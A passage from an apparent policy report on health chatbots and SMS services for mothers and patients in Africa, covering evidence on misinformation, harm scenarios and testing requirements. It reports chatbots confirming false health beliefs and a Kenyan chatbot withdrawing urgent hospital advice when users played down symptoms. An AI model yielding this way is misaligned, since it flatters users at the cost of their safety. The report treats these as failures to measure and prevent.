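Who sends a health message may matter as much as what it says. For *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society organisation with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. During the first COVID-19 lockdown, Kubatana sent its subscribers one short message a week for two weeks in English, Shona and Ndebele. The first message explained how the virus spreads and why people should keep their distance. The second debunked a popular rumour about fake cures.

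Everybody received both messages. Each week, about half of the subscribers, chosen at random, got the message on Monday and the rest got it on Saturday. Kubatana surveyed everyone on the Thursday in between. People who already had the message scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on knowledge, or about seven percentage points more correct answers. This is about three times the effect of PROMPTS on knowledge, but the Zimbabweans answered only three days after reading the message.

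The researchers also estimated how many people were breaking the lockdown, which respondents might not admit if asked directly. They gave some respondents a list of four harmless activities and asked only how many they had done. Others got the same list with a fifth activity, visiting friends or family. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who made such visits. By this measure, 37% of those still waiting for the message had visited friends or family, compared with 7% of those who had read it.

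A 30-percentage-point fall after one text is surprisingly large, and this method gives imprecise estimates. Based on the published significance levels, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points to more than 50. Only 1% to 2% of subscribers answered the survey, and all of them had chosen to hear from Kubatana. Bowles's team warn against assuming that the general public would respond the same way.

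Frequent corrections can also tire people. Kubatana sent three times as many messages as usual, and survey responses halved in the second week. Four people unsubscribed, very few, but unusual for the organisation.

In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022), Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey tested ways to stop about 15,000 Facebook users from sharing false COVID-19 posts. Warning flags and suggestions of related articles had no effect on what people intended to share. *Sustained exposure fact checks can inoculate citizens*, a study with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, got the best results from short text messages and empathetic podcasts. A chatbot should probably give a short, kind explanation instead of a warning label.

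### When the question contains the mistake

In the Zimbabwean survey, 30% of respondents believed that drinking hot water would cure COVID-19. Suppose one of them asks a chatbot how many cups a day he needs. An LLM writes a likely continuation of the text it receives, and most replies to such a question would give a number. The chatbot might suggest eight cups, a harmless amount, but the answer would leave him more confident that hot water is a cure. If he had asked whether hot water cures COVID-19, the same chatbot would probably have answered no.

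Sycophancy can make chatbots more likely to confirm false health beliefs. In Ping and colleagues' test, models accepted only 2.5% of false claims in a first question, so the risk for any one question may be small. But PROMPTS receives 15,000 questions a day. If one in ten contained a false belief, an assumption made only for illustration, that rate would mean about 38 wrong confirmations a day.

The chatbot should first correct the assumption, then address the need behind the question. The man asking about hot water may have a fever and no money for a clinic. A programme can test whether the chatbot corrects assumptions by asking it about the same claim twice, once as an open question and once in a question that takes the claim for granted.

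A false statement can also come from the model's training, with no prompting from the user, as probably happened with HelpMum's vaccination model.

### Can LLMs tell true claims from false ones?

In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer asked seven LLMs to judge short health claims. One set, tested in 21 languages, contained 1,975 statements about food and health that UK or EU regulators have authorised. The models accepted about 97% of them in English and 98% in Portuguese, but 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar differs more from English.

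All of these claims were true, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore show how often models reject sound advice in each language, but not whether models that miss some rumours in English would miss more in Persian.

The other set contained 9,088 true and false claims in English, mostly from the US. The models got between 28% and 44% of them wrong. In the original collection, about 37% of the claims with a clear verdict were false. If this set had about the same mix, a program that always answered "true" would have made fewer errors than the weakest model.

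Topic and source mattered at least as much as language. The models did best on COVID-19 and on claims from Fox News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They did worst on general health topics and on summaries of research in *Nature*. Garg and Fetzer noticed that models did better on short sentences that named one source, such as "The CDC says", than on long, cautious ones.

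False rumours often name an authority too. A forwarded message that begins "WHO doctors confirm" has the form the models handled best, and they might be more likely to treat it as true. The study did not test this, but a programme easily could, by presenting the same false claim with and without the name of an official body.

The best models of 2026 probably have lower error rates than these. Most of the seven models tested were small or inexpensive, and they had to answer with a single word or digit, which can lower scores. However, the study included no language from sub-Saharan Africa and did not cover culturally specific remedies.

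They suggest that health agencies and fact-checkers work together to build local sets of claims and keep them up to date. For an African programme, the messages women send to the helpdesk would be a good source, because they contain rumours in the women's own words. The set should include true claims that sound odd, since otherwise a chatbot that dismissed anything unfamiliar would pass the test.

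### Accurate texts with an unwanted effect

In 2009, Google, the Grameen Technology Center and the phone company MTN launched a free service in Uganda that answered questions about sexual health by SMS. Software searched each question for keywords in English or Luganda and replied with one of about 500 messages prepared by two charities. *Mixed-Method Evaluation of a Passive mHealth Sexual Information Texting Service in Uganda*, by Jamison, Karlan and Raffler, reports a test of the service's effects on people in 60 villages.

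Anyone could use the service, so the researchers randomised where it was promoted. Marketing teams visited half the villages three to six times and showed people how it worked. About four months after the campaign ended, 40% of people interviewed in those villages had used the service, compared with 7% in the others.

| Result | Villages without marketing | Villages with marketing |
|---|---|---|
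| Knowledge of HIV and contraception | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Unfaithful in the past three months | 12% | 27% |
| Sexual partners in the past three months, all | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Sexual partners in the past three months, men | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Sexual partners in the past three months, women | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The figures on infidelity come from the same list method used in Zimbabwe. For the number of partners, people rolled a die in private, added the roll to their answer, and reported only the total. Interviewers who asked directly found little or no change in behaviour, so an evaluation that relied on ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

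One possible explanation is that people learned how to protect themselves and felt safe enough to have more partners. Jamison and colleagues doubt this because condom use did not rise. Another possibility is that some women refused their partners after learning about the risks, and some of those men looked for other partners. In the villages with marketing, the share of women who had had sex in the past year was about six percentage points lower. But this explanation is only a guess, and the difference between men and women on this measure could be due to chance.

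The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The marketing raised use of the service by 33 percentage points and infidelity by 15. If the texts caused the whole rise, they led nearly half of the additional users to be unfaithful, although a typical user sent only four texts. The true effect may be much smaller, or the marketing visits may have prompted conversations among people who never texted.

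One possible reason for the lack of any measured gain in knowledge is that people learned things the interviewers did not test. The interviewers asked how HIV spreads and which contraceptives people could name, but only 10% of the service's replies were about HIV, while 31% were about sex and changes in the body. Even so, 92% of users called the information useful or very useful, so a chatbot's high ratings are not evidence that it has taught people what the programme intended.

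None of this is a good reason to withhold sexual health information, but a programme should not assume that accurate answers lead to safer behaviour. It can test this by offering the chatbot to a random half of clinics first and using indirect questions about anything people might hide.

### What to say about traditional remedies

A chatbot's advice about a traditional remedy should depend on whether the remedy itself is dangerous, whether it interferes with a medicine and whether the person is using it instead of getting care. A chatbot that condemns every remedy will be wrong about some and annoy many users, while one that accepts them all will eventually leave a child with malaria untreated. The examples below illustrate these distinctions, but local clinicians should decide what a service advises.

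| What the user is doing | Main danger | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking ginger tea for mild nausea in pregnancy | Very little | Accept it, and say when vomiting needs care |
| Breathing steam to cure COVID-19 | Burns, and a false sense of safety | Say it is not a cure, warn about burns and list the danger signs |
| Taking a herbal mixture along with HIV medicine | Some herbs weaken the medicine | Tell her to keep taking the medicine and ask a nurse or pharmacist about the herbs before taking more |
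| Giving a feverish child herbs instead of a malaria test | Losing time | Send the child for a test today, or to hospital at once if there are danger signs |
| Taking herbs to start labour | Dangerously strong contractions | Warn her clearly, and ask whether she has already taken any |

A remedy's name may not be enough to identify its ingredients. Different sellers can use the same name for mixtures of different plants, and a model may not recognise the word, as with "agbo" in the Hausa study. The chatbot should ask what is in the mixture and what it is for. If the user doesn't know, the chatbot should say that it can't tell whether the mixture is safe.

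Tone affects safety too. A woman who feels the chatbot has mocked her grandmother's advice may stop mentioning remedies, so neither the chatbot nor the nurse will know what she has taken. The chatbot could instead tell the mother of a feverish child, "Many families use these herbs for fever. They don't cure malaria, so please take her for a test today, and tell the nurse what you have given her." This reply acknowledges the custom without endorsing it and tells the mother what to do next.

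A chatbot's politeness must not make its advice unclear. "You may also wish to consider a clinic" is respectful but leaves a mother free to wait. If her child can't drink, the chatbot should first tell her to go to hospital, and discuss herbal remedies later or not at all.

### Who vouches for the answer?

People judge health advice partly by who gives it. Zimbabweans surveyed by Bowles and colleagues trusted international organisations most for COVID-19 information on WhatsApp, followed closely by local charities and civil society groups. The World Bank, drawing on surveys in many countries, distinguishes people who are hesitant about vaccines from the usually much smaller group who firmly refuse them. It recommends addressing hesitant people's specific concerns through a messenger they trust.

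People can come to trust a chatbot through someone they know or recognise. *Supporting Community Health Workers as Vaccine Educators* (Hemmat, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kenyan project that trains community health workers to discuss childhood vaccines. The workers can also share a chatbot with their patients on WhatsApp, according to Veeva's *Supporting CHWs as Vaccine Educators*. TheCable's *WhatsApp chatbot helping Nigerian families cut through layers of vaccine misinformation* reports that a new mother in Yobe, in north-eastern Nigeria, found CARE Nigeria's vaccine chatbot through a Facebook advert showing an influencer she recognised.

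The health worker is better placed to vouch for the chatbot, because she can check its answers and the mother can go back to her. But she also has more to lose, because a family that gets bad advice from the chatbot may stop listening to her about everything else. She should be able to see what the chatbot tells people about vaccines before she recommends it, and to report mistakes to someone who will fix them.

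Some doubts are not factual errors. According to research summarised by The Communication Initiative, people in African settings interpret vaccine messages through their own views of policy and politics. A woman who asks why the government gives away vaccines when the clinic has no painkillers is asking a reasonable question, and a list of facts about side effects won't answer it. Citing the health ministry may not help either if she distrusts it. The chatbot can explain the reason for the advice and suggest that she ask a nurse or other health worker.

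Official advice can also be wrong or out of date. Garg and Fetzer recall that an American president suggested injecting disinfectant against COVID-19 and that an Indian health minister praised cow urine as a cancer cure. More often, advice changes for good reasons, as when Kenya began recommending chlorhexidine for the umbilical cord. A mother who learned to put nothing on her first baby's stump could think the new advice is wrong unless the chatbot explains that the guidance has changed.

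In early 2026 the US CDC ended its universal recommendation for several childhood vaccines and left the decision to parents and their doctors. The Center for Global Development warns that the change could raise doubts abroad about vaccines, including those for hepatitis B and rotavirus, which are routine in much of the world. LLMs learn from a lot of American text, so a chatbot might tell a Kenyan mother that these vaccines are optional.

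A programme can reduce this risk by giving the chatbot the national vaccination schedule and having it state the source and date of its advice. If a user mentions the American change, the chatbot should acknowledge it and explain what her country recommends. When national guidance changes, the programme should rerun its tests on that topic. If the old advice could cause harm, the programme should also write to the women who received it.

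## Which harms are realistic?

A chatbot's mistake usually harms someone only if the user believes the answer, acts on it and misses the chance to get help from someone else. Each of the six scenarios below follows a message through to its outcome and separates the steps that researchers have observed from those that are still assumptions.

The ratings in the table are judgements. Likelihood is how often the whole chain would probably occur in a large service with no specific safeguard against it, and severity is the worst realistic outcome. The last column is based only on the records that such services usually keep.

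| Scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Would the operator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model fails the parent of a child who cannot drink | Low overall, but high if a service uses an untested small model | Death | Blank answers, yes; fluent wrong ones, rarely |
| A pregnant woman plays down a headache and blurred vision, and the chatbot backs down | Medium | Death of mother or baby | Rarely |
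| The advice is right, but the woman can't pay for the journey | High | Death of mother or baby | Rarely |
| A woman reports abuse and gets bad advice, or someone reads her messages | Medium | Serious injury or death | Rarely |
| Pregnancy advice continues after a loss, or goes to a stranger | Very high | Distress and loss of privacy | Only if somebody reports it |
| The chatbot agrees that a patient can stop tuberculosis treatment | Low with a frontier model, medium with a small one | Drug-resistant disease or death | Rarely |

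### A child who cannot drink

A parent in northern Nigeria writes in Hausa that a child with malaria cannot drink. The chatbot, a small model running offline, returns either nothing or fluent advice that doesn't mention going to hospital. The parent waits, and the child gets worse.

Gabriel and colleagues observed the model's part in this chain when they included this case in their test of five small models. Both raters gave the models' Hausa answers average scores close to 0, the score for a wrong or missing answer.

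This scenario assumes that the parent uses such a model and waits after reading its answer. Basic phones can't run one, and PROMPTS uses a model that the study did not test. The harm is therefore unlikely overall, but it would be likely in an offline app tested only in English. The operator could easily count blank replies, but finding the mistakes in fluent ones requires a clinician who reads Hausa.

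### "I'm only tired"

A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant tells a health chatbot that she has a headache and blurred vision. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a condition involving high blood pressure that can lead to seizures. The chatbot tells her to go to hospital, but when she replies that she is only tired, it agrees that she can rest at home.

Mittal and colleagues included these symptoms in their tests of the Kenyan chatbot, but their examples of the chatbot withdrawing its advice involve bleeding, a baby moving less and suspected meningitis. It is reasonable to expect the same failure with these symptoms, because "I'm only tired" is much the same excuse as "babies sleep a lot". The last step, a real woman staying at home because of the chatbot, is an assumption.

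The likelihood is medium because the failure requires both a user who plays down her symptoms and an operator who has not fixed the problem. After its revisions, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its advice in every such scenario. An operator who had not run these tests would rarely notice the failure, since the user would leave reassured and might rate the conversation highly.

### No money for the journey

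In this scenario the chatbot correctly tells a woman who is bleeding heavily to go to hospital. She believes it but has no money for a taxi. The service marks her case as resolved because it has answered her message.

Most of the evidence comes from Kenya, where most women in the PROMPTS trial by Vatsa and colleagues could not easily find money for treatment. A message from one of these women would presumably count as resolved in the monitoring score that Williams describes, but that score can't show whether she reached hospital.

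Services can lose track of a case even when a nurse is paying attention. *Risk factors for stillbirth and neonatal mortality*, the study of the Mobile WACh NEO pilot, describes a mother who wrote that her baby was crying and the umbilical cord had become wet. The nurse asked follow-up questions but got no reply. Three days later the baby was in hospital with dehydration and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

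Four other babies in the pilot died on the way to a health facility or on arrival. The study does not report whether cost delayed any of these families. Harm from such delays is still likely, because many users are poor and it can happen without a software error.

### A report of abuse

A chatbot could tell a woman who reports that a nurse slapped her during labour to visit her nearest clinic, even though that is where it happened. Staff at South Africa's MomConnect helpdesk made this mistake with three women, but no study has observed a chatbot doing so. Forwarding the complaint may not protect her either, because MEASURE Evaluation found that complaints usually went back to the clinic concerned for investigation.

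For a woman whose partner abuses her, the main danger is that he reads the conversation. In the Mobile WACh NEO pilot, 7% of women reported abuse in the past year and 18% had no phone of their own. Both figures were higher at the rural site, at 9.5% and 26%, but the study does not report how many women had both experienced abuse and lacked their own phone. According to Maliwichi and colleagues, a woman without a phone can receive her MomConnect messages on an acquaintance's phone, where the acquaintance could read them.

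These studies did not check whether partners read the messages and became violent, so that final step is an assumption. Some safeguards could add to the danger. The Indian system built by Jha and colleagues scans for mentions of domestic violence and sends a fixed crisis reply. This should prevent careless advice, but a reply that names the violence could expose the woman if her partner has the phone.

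The likelihood is medium because abuse is common but few women seem to write to these services about it. An operator would rarely learn of the harm, since a woman who no longer felt safe would probably stop writing.

### Pregnancy advice after a loss

This scenario has the strongest evidence, because MomConnect kept sending the usual advice to thousands of bereaved women until they opted out.

*Texting Condolences* (Unger, Kinuthia and John-Stewart, 2017) estimates that 23,100 of the 700,000 women MomConnect had messaged would lose a baby, based on South Africa's infant death rate of 33 per 1,000 births. The estimate doesn't include miscarriages or stillbirths.

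A woman who texts STOP loses the whole service. In an earlier Mobile WACh trial, Unger and colleagues found that most women who had a stillbirth or lost a baby wanted to keep receiving messages, and those who had been able to text a nurse wanted to continue doing so. A woman who leaves to avoid baby advice may therefore go without help for an infection or depression, although no study has examined whether this happens.

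Messages also reach strangers, as some of MomConnect's did. A text about breastfeeding would do a stranger little harm. It would be more serious if a phone number's new owner wrote to a chatbot and its reply mentioned the previous owner's HIV treatment, but this is an assumption.

The main harm is distress, so this scenario is less severe than the others. Unless operators ask women or have a link to hospital records, they learn of a loss only if the grieving woman tells them.

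### Stopping tuberculosis treatment

Suppose a man feels well after two months of a six-month course of tuberculosis drugs and asks a chatbot in Hausa whether he can stop. The chatbot says yes, so he stops. The disease returns, perhaps now resistant to rifampicin, one of the main drugs, and he may infect his family.

Gabriel and colleagues asked their models this question. The small models rarely gave good answers in Hausa about tuberculosis, but their average score doesn't show how many told the patient he could stop. The frontier model followed the national guidelines, but it received only one message and might have answered differently if he had argued.

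The remaining steps are assumptions about the patient. He may trust his clinic more than a chatbot, and a nurse may notice when he fails to collect his next pills. The chatbot's operator would rarely learn of a relapse, because it could come months later and appear only in the clinic's records.

### What happens to 1,000 emergencies?

The table follows 1,000 women who have an emergency or whose baby has one. Unlike the earlier example of 100 women, it includes those who never text. Every percentage except the 86.7% is an assumption.

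| Step | Share who get through | Women remaining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an emergency | | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Write to the service | 50% | 500 | Assumption |
| Software recognises the emergency | 86.7% | 434 | Test by Jha and colleagues |
| Chatbot keeps to its urgent advice | 90% | 390 | Assumption |
| Reach care | 60% | 234 | Assumption |

Perfect recognition alone would raise the final figure from 234 to 270. If instead the chatbot never withdrew its advice, the figure would be 260. Raising the share who reach care from 60% to 80% would have the largest effect, bringing the figure to 312.

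The 86.7% comes from messages based on invented patients. Noora Health's system recognised 81% of emergencies in real messages, and using that rate instead would lower the final figure to 219.

The largest loss is at the first step, where half the women never write, and even this may be optimistic. In the Mobile WACh NEO pilot, 92% of women sent at least one message at some point, but far fewer wrote about a problem just before a crisis:

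| What happened | Mothers | Had texted a concern beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stillbirth | 13 | 3 |
| Baby went into hospital and survived | 12 | 4 |
| Baby died after going home, or possibly did | 11 | 1 |

In total, 8 of the 36 mothers (22%) had written. If the same share of the 1,000 women wrote and the other figures stayed the same, only 104 would reach care through the service.

A chatbot might do better than the pilot, because the pilot's nurses replied only during office hours and 43% of messages arrived outside them. But some emergencies leave no time to write. One mother heard her six-day-old baby gasping at 3 a.m., and the baby stopped breathing a few minutes later. Many stillbirths have no warning signs that a mother could report.

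### Is a flawed service better than none?

Some of the 234 women would have gone for care anyway. In the pilot, 12 babies were admitted to hospital and survived, and eight of their mothers had not texted a nurse about the illness first. A service can also do harm by reassuring a woman who would otherwise have sought care.

Suppose that 40% of the 500 women who write would have reached care without the service, that firm advice to seek urgent care raises this to 60%, and that a reply that omits or withdraws this advice lowers it to 20%. These figures are all assumptions.

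| Women who write | Number | Reach care without the service | Reach care with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get firm urgent advice | 390 | 156 | 234 |
| Get none, or the chatbot withdraws it | 110 | 44 | 22 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 256 |

The service would then get 56 more women to care instead of 234. With these assumptions, it does more good than harm only if it gives firm urgent advice to more than half of the women who write about an emergency. The first version of the Kenyan chatbot might not have met that standard, since it usually made its advice less urgent when users played down their symptoms.

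Having no service also causes harm outside emergencies. PROMPTS answers questions from women using public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties, according to NPR. Without it, some of them would ask a relative or a general-purpose chatbot, and others would ask nobody. They would also lose the scheduled messages.

### Incidents and closures

There seems to be no well-documented case of a health chatbot in Africa injuring or killing a patient. This is weak evidence of safety, because in most of the six scenarios the operator would rarely learn of the harm. Most recorded failures come from tests with simulated users, or from older services where staff mishandled complaints or systems sent baby advice to bereaved mothers.

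Sudden closures are better documented. One example is Babyl, which let Rwandans consult doctors and nurses by mobile phone. It began in 2016, and in March 2020 it signed a 10-year partnership with the government, according to allAfrica. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that Babyl claimed 2.8 million users by the end of 2022, about a fifth of the population, and 4,000 consultations a day. Another count of enrolment is 2 million.

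The service failed because its British parent company, Babylon, lost $221.4 million in 2022 and ran out of money in 2023, for reasons that had little to do with Rwanda. That August, The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) described the health ministry as rushing to protect access to digital care. Babyl stopped operating in September, less than four years into the agreement.

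At 4,000 a day, each month without a replacement would mean about 120,000 fewer consultations. Many patients presumably went to a clinic instead, but some may have waited longer or gone without care. The number who became sicker as a result is unknown.

Services for health workers can disappear too. *Angst as South Africa's HIV & TB Healthcare Worker Hotline goes offline* (Ismail, 2026) reports that a Cape Town hotline has been suspended for lack of funding, after advising health workers across South Africa on HIV and tuberculosis for nearly 20 years. When a patient stops tuberculosis treatment early, a nurse in a remote clinic now has one fewer place to ask what to do.

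Chatbots face the same financial risk, plus the risk that an outside company withdraws the model they run on. PROMPTS depends mainly on philanthropy, so a funder could end the service even if the software worked well. A sudden closure could be worse than never having had the service, because a mother used to getting answers within minutes might lose time waiting for a reply that never comes.

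## What should a chatbot have to show before and after launch?

An operator who waits for complaints would rarely learn of most harms, so a programme has to look for dangerous failures itself, before launch and for as long as women use the service.

Evidence from older phone services and newer tests of LLMs supports eleven requirements. Five address problems that researchers have measured in several studies or among large numbers of users. The other six address failures that have also occurred, but the exact rule, or its likely benefit, is a matter of judgement. No trial seems to have shown that meeting any of these requirements saves lives.

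### Requirements with strong evidence

| Rule | Finding behind it | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the deployed service in every language it offers | Across 14 models, average accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 29 points lower in isiZulu | Send the same questions in each language | Independent clinicians who speak the language |
| Cope with mixed languages and everyday spelling | 11% of sampled MomConnect questions mixed languages | Compare real messages with tidy one-language versions; the urgency of the advice must match | Native speakers and a nurse |
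| Keep missed emergencies below a ceiling | Two Indian systems missed 13% and 19% | Use about 300 confirmed emergencies per language | Independent clinicians |
| Keep to urgent advice unless a new fact changes the case | A Kenyan chatbot at first did so in 2 of 9 scenarios, and many models gave way in larger tests | Hold paired conversations, with and without excuses | Testers from outside the company |
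| Stop pregnancy messages after a loss, and notice when a number changes hands | Losses led about 7,200 women to leave MomConnect in 2016 | Mention a loss in passing, then check the next two weeks of messages | The operator, advised by bereaved mothers |

Testers should use the same phone number and channel that the women will use. Testing the whole service can reveal when one safeguard weakens another. When Jha and colleagues added an urgency check to their Indian chatbot, the chatbot flagged emergencies better but matched the user's language less well, because the urgent replies were only in English.

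An LLM can help to score the answers, but it should not decide whether a service is ready. The LLM judge in Jha's study at first agreed with experts only 68% of the time. It marked down honest answers of "I don't know", gave high scores to fluent but unsupported claims, and marked advice that followed India's guidelines as wrong. After the team gave it the documents behind each answer, 81% of its correctness scores were within half a point of the experts' average on a three-point scale, about as close as the experts were to one another. The team used the judge to compare versions of the chatbot and relied on clinicians for the final safety assessment.

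A new service could start with a simple rule that only a nurse may withdraw urgent advice. This would create extra work when a woman's symptoms turn out to come from a missed meal, but compliance is easy to check in the logs. The programme could relax the rule once the chatbot had passed the paired tests.

The service should stop sending a woman pregnancy messages on the day she confirms a loss. A changed number is harder to detect. If texts fail for weeks and then start arriving again, the number may have a new owner, so the service should ask who is using it before sending anything personal.

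### Requirements that rest more on judgement

| Rule | Finding behind it | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse takes over within a stated time | The median wait at MomConnect's helpdesk was 4 hours | Send mock emergencies at random hours and time the response | The health ministry or outside testers |
| Staff follow up every urgent referral the next day | PROMPTS did not clearly increase care-seeking for danger signs | Count how many referred women a clinic has seen | The operator, with the ministry checking some clinic registers |
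| Women can report violence privately | MomConnect staff sent three women back to the clinic that had mistreated them | Send scripted reports, then check what stays on the phone and who receives the complaint | A women's support organisation |
| The chatbot corrects false beliefs, including those built into a question | Five models gave in to 7% of challenges to correct medical answers | Ask about each claim openly, then in a question that assumes it is true | Local clinicians and fact-checkers |
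| The operator monitors the service and reports incidents | PROMPTS slowed to 45 seconds a reply in Ghana without setting off an alarm | Review a weekly sample in each language and every suspected missed emergency | The operator, with a yearly outside audit |
| A funded closure plan exists before launch | Rwanda's Babyl closed less than four years into a 10-year agreement | Check the reserve fund and rehearse the closure | The ministry or main funder |

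No study shows how quickly a nurse has to respond. Ten minutes seems a reasonable limit for signs of immediate danger, since PROMPTS reports answering high-priority cases within one minute. The limit should apply to at least 95% of cases, because the median can be short even when waits at night are very long. A service without night staff should tell the woman so at once and give her a number that somebody will answer.

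The ministry should require the operator to try to contact every woman it refers, but should not set a target for how many reach a clinic. The operator can't control the roads or the price of a taxi, and it could meet such a target by referring fewer of the women who have the most trouble travelling. The operator should still publish the number who arrived.

The reply to a report of violence may appear on a locked screen, so it should reveal little, for example "We can call you. When is a good time?" A complaint about a clinic should go to somebody who doesn't work there.

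A closure plan should give users at least three months' notice and set aside enough money for nurses to keep answering urgent messages during that time. After the service closes, an automatic reply in each language should tell anyone who writes where to get help. The plan must also specify who will keep or delete the women's messages, which may include their HIV status.

### How many emergencies does a test need?

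If a chatbot misses 1% of emergencies, the chance that it recognises 300 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and the chance is smaller if the miss rate is higher. Zero misses in 300 cases therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When a test finds no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

A good result in Swahili reveals little about Hausa, so each language needs its own 300 cases, and four languages need 1,200. If many women mix languages, a fifth set of mixed messages would bring the total to 1,500. The numbers rise if the chatbot makes any mistakes:

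| Highest acceptable miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |

The programme has to set the number of cases in advance. If it kept adding cases after each miss until the result looked good, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

A reasonable limit for a chatbot that answers by itself would be to miss no more than 1% of messages with signs of immediate danger and 5% of those about problems that need care the same day. Jha's system would fail on both, since it missed 2 of 45 immediate emergencies and 10 of 45 same-day ones. The limits are strict because even a low miss rate means many missed emergencies in a large service. In the earlier example of 450,000 messages a month, a system as accurate as Jha's would miss about 600 emergencies a month, while one with a 1% miss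 rate would miss 45. Software with a higher miss rate can still be useful as long as nurses read every message.

The programme also needs to limit false alarms, because a chatbot could avoid missing anyone by sending everyone to hospital. The limit should depend on how many alerts the nurses can answer within the stated time.

Clinicians at Noora Health disagreed on 17% of messages. With that much disagreement, a programme cannot measure a 1% miss rate across all messages. The 1% ceiling should apply to cases that two clinicians have independently called emergencies, and the programme should report disputed cases separately.

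A set of 300 cases can also include too few of a particular danger sign. If only 10 cases concern newborns who won't feed, a chatbot that gets all 10 right could still have a miss rate of up to 26% for that sign. Each major danger sign therefore needs a reasonable number of cases.

Small samples provide equally weak evidence about ordinary answers. Experts reviewed 59 answers for Jha's team and found no serious safety problems, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.1%. At that rate, a service that receives 15,000 questions a day, as PROMPTS does, would give about 900 unsafe answers a day.

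### Where would the cases come from?

If 1% of messages are urgent, a programme needs about 30,000 real messages in each language to find 300 urgent ones. A nurse reading two a minute would take 250 hours per language, and a second nurse would have to check at least the messages that might be urgent. At Noora, where at least 15% of messages seem to be urgent, 2,000 messages would be enough.

For smaller languages, waiting for enough messages may be a bigger problem than reading them. PROMPTS receives 30,000 questions in two days, though not that many in every language. MomConnect's helpdesk gets about 25,000 messages a month. If 4.5% are still entirely in isiZulu, as in the older sample, collecting 30,000 would take more than two years, and collecting as many in isiXhosa would take about three.

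A programme can save time by searching for messages that are likely to be urgent, such as those that mention bleeding or that nurses have already escalated. However, emergencies that are easy to find by searching are often easy for the chatbot to recognise too. Suppose a search finds 240 of 300 emergencies, and the other 60 use vague or unusual words. A chatbot that recognised 99% of the first group but only half of the second would appear to miss 1% of emergencies if tested only on the search results, but it would actually miss about 11%. To detect this difference, nurses also need to read a random sample of the messages the search left out, and the programme must weight the emergencies they find there to represent those in the messages that weren't sampled.

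Clinicians can write more cases for dangers too rare to collect real examples of. Simulated users can then turn these cases into conversations, which is the only safe way to test, before any woman depends on a chatbot, whether it backs down when a user disagrees. Invented cases also let testers change one fact at a time and compare languages fairly.

Simulated cases can't show how often real women leave out the decisive symptom, or which words they use for it. Ten rewordings of one case are not ten independent cases, because a chatbot that doesn't recognise the symptom may fail all ten. A programme should report results for real, added and simulated cases separately, and make the 1% claim only for the kind of case it has tested.

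### A launch in four stages

A programme can start helping people before it finishes all this testing by having nurses check everything at first and reducing their role as the evidence grows.

| Stage | What women receive | Move on when | Stop or step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The usual replies from staff, while the chatbot drafts answers that nobody sends | Drafts are at least as safe as staff replies in each language | Drafts contain repeated dangerous errors |
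| Staff-approved replies | Drafts that a nurse has checked | Nurses catch planted errors and rarely have to correct advice | Nurses approve dangerous drafts, or urgent messages wait too long |
| Limited automatic replies | Automatic answers on subjects without symptoms, such as appointments; nurses handle the rest | The service meets the ceilings and passes the tests for keeping to urgent advice | Messages about symptoms get automatic answers, or a serious incident occurs |
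| Wider use | Automatic answers on most subjects, added one language at a time | | The miss rate exceeds the ceiling, or the supplier changes the model |

The silent trial uses real messages at no risk to the women, but it can test only the chatbot's next reply. A woman's second message responds to what the nurse wrote, so the trial can't show how she would have answered the chatbot. Longer exchanges have to be tested in simulated conversations.

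In the second stage, staff time becomes the main limit. If a nurse took one minute to check each draft, PROMPTS's 15,000 daily questions would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts, so the programme would have to begin with a small group of women. To test whether the nurses are really checking, it should also add a few drafts with deliberate mistakes, which the system will not send even if a nurse approves them, and count how many are approved.

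In the third stage, the programme can run a randomised trial by introducing automatic replies at half of its clinics, chosen at random, and comparing how quickly women in the two groups reach care. The other clinics keep the existing service while they wait, so nobody loses help they already had.

One missed emergency is a reason to investigate that case. If it led to serious harm, the chatbot should stop answering on that subject until clinicians have found the cause. A single miss does not show that the miss rate exceeds the 1% ceiling, because a system exactly at the ceiling would miss about three in every 300 emergencies. Such a system would miss seven or more in 300 only about 3% of the time, so at that level the programme should return to staff-approved replies.

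When the chatbot is stopped, women must still get a reply, which should be a prewritten message that lists the danger signs and gives a number to call. If the model changes, the service should return to the silent trial, which a busy programme could finish in days for its main languages. If a supplier withdrew the old model without warning, women would receive the prewritten message until the new model had completed the trial.

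### When does a chatbot count as a medical device?

South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all draw on the work of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which treats some software as a medical device in its own right, depending on the purpose its maker intends. A chatbot that only explains what to pack for the birth probably doesn't count, but one that tells a woman whether her bleeding needs hospital care probably does.

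South Africa's health products regulator, SAHPRA, sets out its position in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Its definition covers software, including mobile apps, intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease. It also covers the "control of conception", so some contraception chatbots might count as medical devices.

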